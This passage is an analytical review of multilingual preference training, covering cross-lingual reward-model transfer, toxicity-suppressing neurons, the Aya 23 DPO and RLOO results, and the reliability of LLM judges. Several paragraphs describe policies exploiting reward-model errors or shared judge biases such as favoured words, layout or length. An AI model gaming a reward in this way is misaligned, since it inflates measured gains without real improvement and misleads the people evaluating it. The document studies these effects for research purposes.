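In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this on summarization in six languages and dialogue in three. They trained each reward model on human judgments in one language, then used it in another, either for reinforcement learning or for best-of-n, which samples several answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. In the best cases, human raters preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time.

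They also compared borrowing a reward model from another language with translating the judgments and training a new reward model for each language. Across 30 language pairs, using best-of-n, borrowed reward models gave an average win rate of 58.8%, against 57.5% for models trained on translated judgments. The difference is small, but borrowing also requires less training, because one reward model can serve every language.

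A reward model trained on another language sometimes even worked better than one trained on the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the policy then has fewer chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a Spanish reward model overrates answers that contain certain Spanish words. A Spanish policy can learn to use those words, but a Russian policy will rarely write them. There is little direct evidence for this explanation. A simple model based on word counts predicted the reward scores slightly better when the reward model was scoring text in its own language, explaining 65% of the variation instead of 63%.

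English was usually a good source language, but the team could not use language family or the amount of pretraining data to predict which pairs would work well. When they used reinforcement learning for English summarization, the Vietnamese reward model helped more than any other non-English one. Training reward models on two languages brought no noticeable improvement, whereas the Cohere team saw gains when it went from one training language to five.

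Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, make a stronger case for English. They translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained a separate reward model on each version, and tested how often each model picked the better of two answers. The English reward models beat the ones trained in the test language by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average, in all four languages and with both base models they tried.

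On ordinary chat, the English reward model built on Llama 3.2 was right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the Chinese one was right 68.7%. The Chinese average hides this weakness because the English model's 26.7-point gain on reasoning questions more than offset it.

Hong and colleagues think English reward models did better because training in English disturbs the base model's internal representations least. In their measurements, training reward models in other languages, especially Korean, tended to push the representations of different languages closer together. But the English data were original and the other four versions were machine translations, so the English reward models may also have done better because they learned from cleaner text. Cleaner text could matter most for code and mathematics, which are easy to damage in translation.

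The advantage carried over to policy training. The team had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 10,000 translated prompts four times each, used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers to each, and trained on those pairs with DPO. Using the English reward model worked at least as well as using the one trained in the target language in all four cases.

In both studies, though, the policy was still trained on scores for its own answers in the target language. The Cohere models had no such training in their unseen languages, so their improvement in those languages is evidence of another kind of transfer, within the policy.

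### How a preference can spread

The best account of how this could happen comes from work on toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train several models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a harmless continuation as the chosen answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. They then gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

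They also tested Aya 23 8B, and its share fell from 56.8% to 23.2%. The drop may have been smaller because they adjusted less than 2% of the trainable parameters in the larger models. The training also made Aya 23's continuations less varied and somewhat less fluent.

English-only DPO on Aya 23 more than halved this measure of toxicity in one study but barely improved answers outside English in the other. The two measures aren't comparable, but the contrast suggests that DPO's weak transfer in the Cohere study isn't a fixed property of the algorithm and probably depends on what the pairs teach. Toxicity is one recognizable behavior that a model can suppress, while Command and Command R+ answers differ in many small ways. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which another kind of safety training, teaching models to refuse malicious requests, transferred poorly to other languages.

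To find the mechanism, they looked inside mGPT at its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Leaving out some details, the output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \phi(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The key vector $k_j$ detects a pattern in $x$. When $x$ contains that pattern, the activation $\phi(k_j \cdot x)$ is large, and the layer adds more of the value vector $v_j$, which makes certain tokens more likely to come next.

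The team trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic English comments and found the 100 value vectors most similar to what it had learned. Thirty-six of the neurons these vectors belong to were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Many of the 36 neurons' value vectors raised the probability of related words in several languages, such as words about sex in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian for one vector. The key vectors were multilingual too, since toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons.

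Li and colleagues then lowered the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, without any training. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, which is strong evidence that the neurons help cause toxic output. DPO on English pairs also reduced the activations of these shared neurons in every language.

If that is right, transfer should be strongest where a language's representations line up with those of English. The team measured this alignment by how often mGPT's representation of a sentence could be used to find its English translation. The correlation between this accuracy and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, but they also had the least pretraining data of the 17 languages, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of similarity to English from that of how well the model knew each language.

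Something similar might explain the Cohere results, since Aya 23 had substantial training in all 23 languages. But nobody has shown that a broad preference for better answers depends on a small set of shared neurons, as toxicity in mGPT seems to.

### Evidence from reasoning tasks

The widest comparison of training languages concerns reasoning rather than preferences. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic and mathematics puzzles, in 11 languages separately and then in all of them together. Its algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several answers to the same prompt, as RLOO does. The study used no reward model, because the main reward came from an automatic check that the final answer was correct.

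Most of the improvement carried over between languages. Training in French raised French scores on familiar kinds of puzzle by 25.6 points, and training in Spanish raised French scores by only a point less. English was often not the best source language. Models trained on all 11 languages improved by 24.2 points in Italian and 26.6 in Korean, which were not among them. The languages left out gained about as much as those included, as with the Cohere team's RLOO model.

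Transfer was weaker for languages with little pretraining data. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili, but by at most 20.5 after training in any other single language.

Dobler and colleagues also found severe losses that did not show in the average gains. Some Qwen3 models trained only in Swahili or Telugu became much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content, while keeping their performance in the training language. Several models trained without English prompts got worse at hard mathematics in many languages. Each configuration was run only once, so some details may not repeat. Both mixtures used for the Cohere study's unseen-language results included English, which may have offered some protection. However, a loss confined to one or two of the 18 languages would not be visible in the study's averages.

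## How far did the trained models beat their baselines, and can the scores be trusted?

The trained models beat three popular rival models by wide margins on average, but Aya 23 already had most of that lead before preference training. Dang and colleagues compared the original Aya 23 8B and its DPO and RLOO versions with Google's Gemma-1.1-7B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The DPO and RLOO versions were both trained on the large 23-language mixture. The table gives average win rates over all 23 languages, with net win rates in brackets.

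| Model | Against Gemma-1.1 | Against Llama-3 | Against Mistral-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, no preference training | 62.1% (32.7) | 66.6% (37.2) | 69.0% (42.2) |
| DPO | 67.7% (40.6) | 71.0% (46.3) | 74.7% (52.9) |
| RLOO | 69.5% (43.2) | 72.4% (48.4) | 77.5% (58.6) |

RLOO raised Aya 23's win rates by 5.8 to 8.5 points, and DPO raised them by 4.4 to 5.7. Measured by net win rate, Aya 23 already had roughly three quarters of the RLOO model's lead over each rival before preference training.

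The paper's abstract combines results from two models and presents them as those of one "preference-trained model." The RLOO model trained on five languages won 54.4% of comparisons against Aya 23. The one trained on the large 23-language mixture won 53.4% against Aya 23 and at least 69.5% against Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The difference against Aya 23 is small, but the paper doesn't report how the five-language model does against the other three.

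### What the averages hide

Three tables in the preprint break down the large RLOO model's results against each rival by language. Dang and colleagues left them out of the conference version. They also dropped the word "averaged" from their summary of the results "across all 23 languages", so a reader could easily think the model had won in every language. This selection shows win rates followed by loss rates, in percent.

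| Language | Aya 23 | Gemma-1.1 | Llama-3 | Mistral-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.0 / 35.0 | 53.0 / 39.5 | 37.5 / 59.0 | 36.5 / 57.5 |
| French | 49.5 / 42.5 | 60.5 / 33.5 | 46.0 / 48.5 | 58.0 / 36.5 |
| Spanish | 55.5 / 36.5 | 58.5 / 36.5 | 51.5 / 44.0 | 64.0 / 32.5 |
| German | 54.0 / 35.5 | 65.0 / 28.5 | 64.0 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 23.5 |
| Chinese | 50.5 / 39.5 | 59.0 / 36.0 | 84.0 / 11.0 | 71.0 / 24.0 |
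| Hindi | 62.0 / 26.0 | 62.5 / 30.5 | 78.0 / 15.5 | 94.5 / 3.0 |
| Korean | 50.5 / 40.0 | 64.0 / 31.5 | 89.0 / 7.5 | 86.5 / 8.5 |
| Greek | 50.5 / 42.5 | 88.5 / 9.5 | 81.0 / 13.0 | 97.0 / 0.5 |

In English, the RLOO model lost to both Llama-3 and Mistral by about 21 points, or roughly three standard errors. It won an average of 51% of comparisons against Llama-3 in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and 80% in the other 17 languages.

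The Greek results show that preference training contributed little to some of the largest wins. The RLOO model lost just one of 200 comparisons with Mistral, but its net win rate against the original Aya 23 was only 8 points, so Aya 23 must already have been far ahead of Mistral.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the three rival models don't explicitly claim to support many languages, but included them because multilingual users rely on them heavily. Gemma's training data was primarily English, while over 5% of Llama 3's was high-quality text in other languages.

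The judge's instructions probably widened the gap. The first of their four rules for a good answer is that it should be in the specified language, so a rival that responds to a Korean question with an excellent paragraph in English will probably lose. This might explain why Llama-3 did much better than Gemma in English but much worse in Korean and Chinese. That is only an inference, because the team did not report how often each model used the wrong language. An answer in the wrong language is a failure for most users, so these wins matter, but they mainly reflect the languages that Aya 23 learned in pretraining and SFT.

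The comparison with the original Aya 23 avoids this problem, since both models cover all 23 languages. The large RLOO model beat Aya 23 in every language, with net win rates from 7.0 points in French to 36.0 in Hindi. The large DPO model won in 22 languages and lost by 10.5 points in Spanish. The standard error for one language is 6 or 7 points, so the order of the languages means little. But RLOO's wins in all 23 languages are hard to attribute to chance, even though the results aren't fully independent because every language uses the same prompts.

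The lead over rivals also depended on which rivals and prompts were used. All the open-ended results in the preference study come from Dolly prompts. When Dang and colleagues evaluated Aya Expanse later in 2024, they used m-ArenaHard, a harder set of 500 prompts in 23 languages. The original Aya 23 8B won only 39.1% of its m-ArenaHard comparisons with Gemma 2 9B, which Google had released in June. Aya Expanse 8B won 83.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on the Dolly prompts but 70.6% on m-ArenaHard. The team attributed such differences to Dolly's easier prompts and to having trained on instructions from the same source.

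### Summaries and answer length

The gains over Aya 23 were much larger on the 15-language summarization test, which uses news articles from the XLSum collection. RLOO did best with the smaller 23-language mixture, winning 70.7% of comparisons and losing 25.3%, while DPO did best with the larger one, winning 56.7% and losing 37.5%.

Answer length could have inflated these results, because LLM judges often favor longer answers and DPO tends to produce them. Summaries averaged 138 tokens for Aya 23, 234 for the best DPO model and 171 for the best RLOO model. Dang and colleagues argue that length is unlikely to explain RLOO's large gains, because its summaries were similar in length to Aya 23's.

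That is only partly convincing. RLOO's summaries were 24% longer than Aya 23's, and the judge's instructions don't mention brevity. The DPO result is better evidence, since DPO's summaries were 70% longer than Aya 23's but won much less often than RLOO's. Length therefore can't explain why RLOO did better than DPO, but it may have contributed to both methods' gains over Aya 23, especially DPO's. A length-controlled win rate, which estimates how a model would do if its answers were no longer than its opponent's, would have helped show how much. The paper doesn't give answer lengths for Dolly.

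The team also limited prompts in the summarization test to 512 tokens. Many news articles are longer than that, so the models may often have summarized only the opening.

### What did the training cost?

Alignment training can make a model worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. To check for this, the team ran Aya 23 and its two trained versions on standard tests with fixed correct answers. Scores are percentages.

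| Test | Aya 23 | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, average of three tests | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| mMMLU, exam questions in 15 languages | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.0 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in 7 languages | 36.6 | 36.1 | 35.1 |

The largest drop was in Spanish mathematics, where RLOO's score fell from 45.2% to 38.4%. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so the RLOO model solved 17 fewer. Spanish accounts for about two thirds of the fall in RLOO's average. One drop of this size could easily be chance, because the table covers 14 single-language differences, each with a standard error of about 4.4 points if the two models' results are independent.

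Dang and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax was minimal, and these test results support that. Since the model's knowledge was about the same as before and its mathematics was no better, the improvement measured by the judge probably comes from how the model writes and how fully it answers.

### How reliable is the judge?

The win rates depend entirely on LLM judges, because the team collected no new human ratings. Dang and colleagues give two reasons to trust the main judge, GPT-4 Turbo. They used a different model as the reward model, to avoid the bias of training and testing with the same one. They also cite earlier studies, including the paper that introduced Aya 101, that found LLM judgments correlate highly with human ones.

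For the conference version, Dang and colleagues added a second judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which compared the large RLOO model with the same four opponents. Net win rates are in brackets.

| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 53.4% (16.4) | 49.9% (12.8) |
| Gemma-1.1 | 69.5% (43.2) | 77.9% (59.3) |
| Llama-3 | 72.4% (48.4) | 75.9% (56.2) |
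| Mistral-v0.3 | 77.5% (58.6) | 82.1% (67.5) |

Both judges favored the RLOO model in all four comparisons, so the wins are unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4 Turbo. The size of the wins is less certain, since the two judges differ by 16 points on Gemma. The RLOO model was the only trained model Claude judged, so the comparisons between DPO and RLOO, and between training mixtures, rely on GPT-4 Turbo alone.

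In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured how often models like GPT-4 Turbo pick the better of two answers. They translated about 2,900 English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into languages that include all 22 non-English languages in the Cohere study. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better answer 83.5% of the time on average, the highest score of any model they tested. Its accuracy ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Compared with English, its accuracy was 3.6 points lower on hard chat questions and 3.2 points lower on safety.

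An error rate of about one in six is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever model wrote it. Leaving ties aside,

$$\text{observed net win rate} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true net win rate}$$

With $e = 0.165$, a true lead of 25 points would show up as about 17. Random errors therefore make a real lead look smaller and don't create one on average, though a systematic preference, such as one for longer answers, can.

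In M-RewardBench's non-English chat, safety and reasoning pairs, both answers are translations from English, so the results don't show whether a judge notices translationese. This limitation matters here because most of the DPO pairs were meant to discourage translationese.

Judges can also apply different standards in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the consistency of their verdicts across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its best scores were only 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. This inconsistency makes it risky to conclude that Hindi gained more than French, but it matters less when the same judge compares two models in the same language.

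### Does the judge share the reward model's tastes?

If the reward model and the judge both favor a certain layout or length, RLOO training can raise the win rate even if human readers see no improvement. Using two separate models protects against biases specific to one of them, but not against biases they share.

The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed 87.3% of the time when comparing Command and Command R+ answers, but those answers were often easy to tell apart. The two may agree less often about answers from Aya 23 and its trained version, which are much more similar, so the figure doesn't establish how closely their preferences match. High agreement suggests that the reward model is sound if GPT-4 Turbo is a sound judge, but it also makes GPT-4 Turbo a less independent check on the training.

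Later work shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Dang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was biased toward their own Aya Expanse models. Against Gemma 2 9B, it gave Aya Expanse 8B a win rate 9.3 points higher than GPT-4o did, so they reported GPT-4o's results. That gap is larger than the 7.1 points that the whole preference training stage added to the model's win rate.

Zhang and colleagues used two judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral-Small, which disagreed even more. With Qwen as judge, the trained aya-3B had a win rate against the original of 61.0% in Danish and 55.5% in English, compared with 49.3% and 47.4% with Magistral. Against Google's Gemma 3 4B, the trained model closed some of the gap in all seven languages when Qwen was the judge, but only in English when Magistral was.

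Zhang and colleagues think Magistral is the less reliable judge because it scored 78.9% on M-RewardBench, compared with Qwen's 90.8%. Random errors at those rates would explain only part of the disagreement. By the formula above, they would have lowered the Danish score from 61.0% under Qwen to about 58% under Magistral. The judges may make more mistakes on such similar answers, or their preferences may differ.

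Human ratings are the obvious way to resolve such disagreements, but researchers often skip them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges for several languages or for low-resource ones. In 23, researchers checked the judge against human judgments or known correct labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English, where a check is least needed. The survey recommends having people evaluate at least a small sample in low-resource languages. A few hundred judgments from native speakers of Greek, Hindi and Turkish would have made the Cohere results much easier to interpret.

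### Safety

The team did not measure safety, although their introduction warns that neglecting languages other than English risks creating security flaws for all users. They did not test whether training made Aya 23 more or less willing to help with harmful requests in any language, and the win rates don't measure this either. One of the judge's four rules is that an answer should do what the prompt asks, so the judge might have marked a model down for refusing a harmful request.
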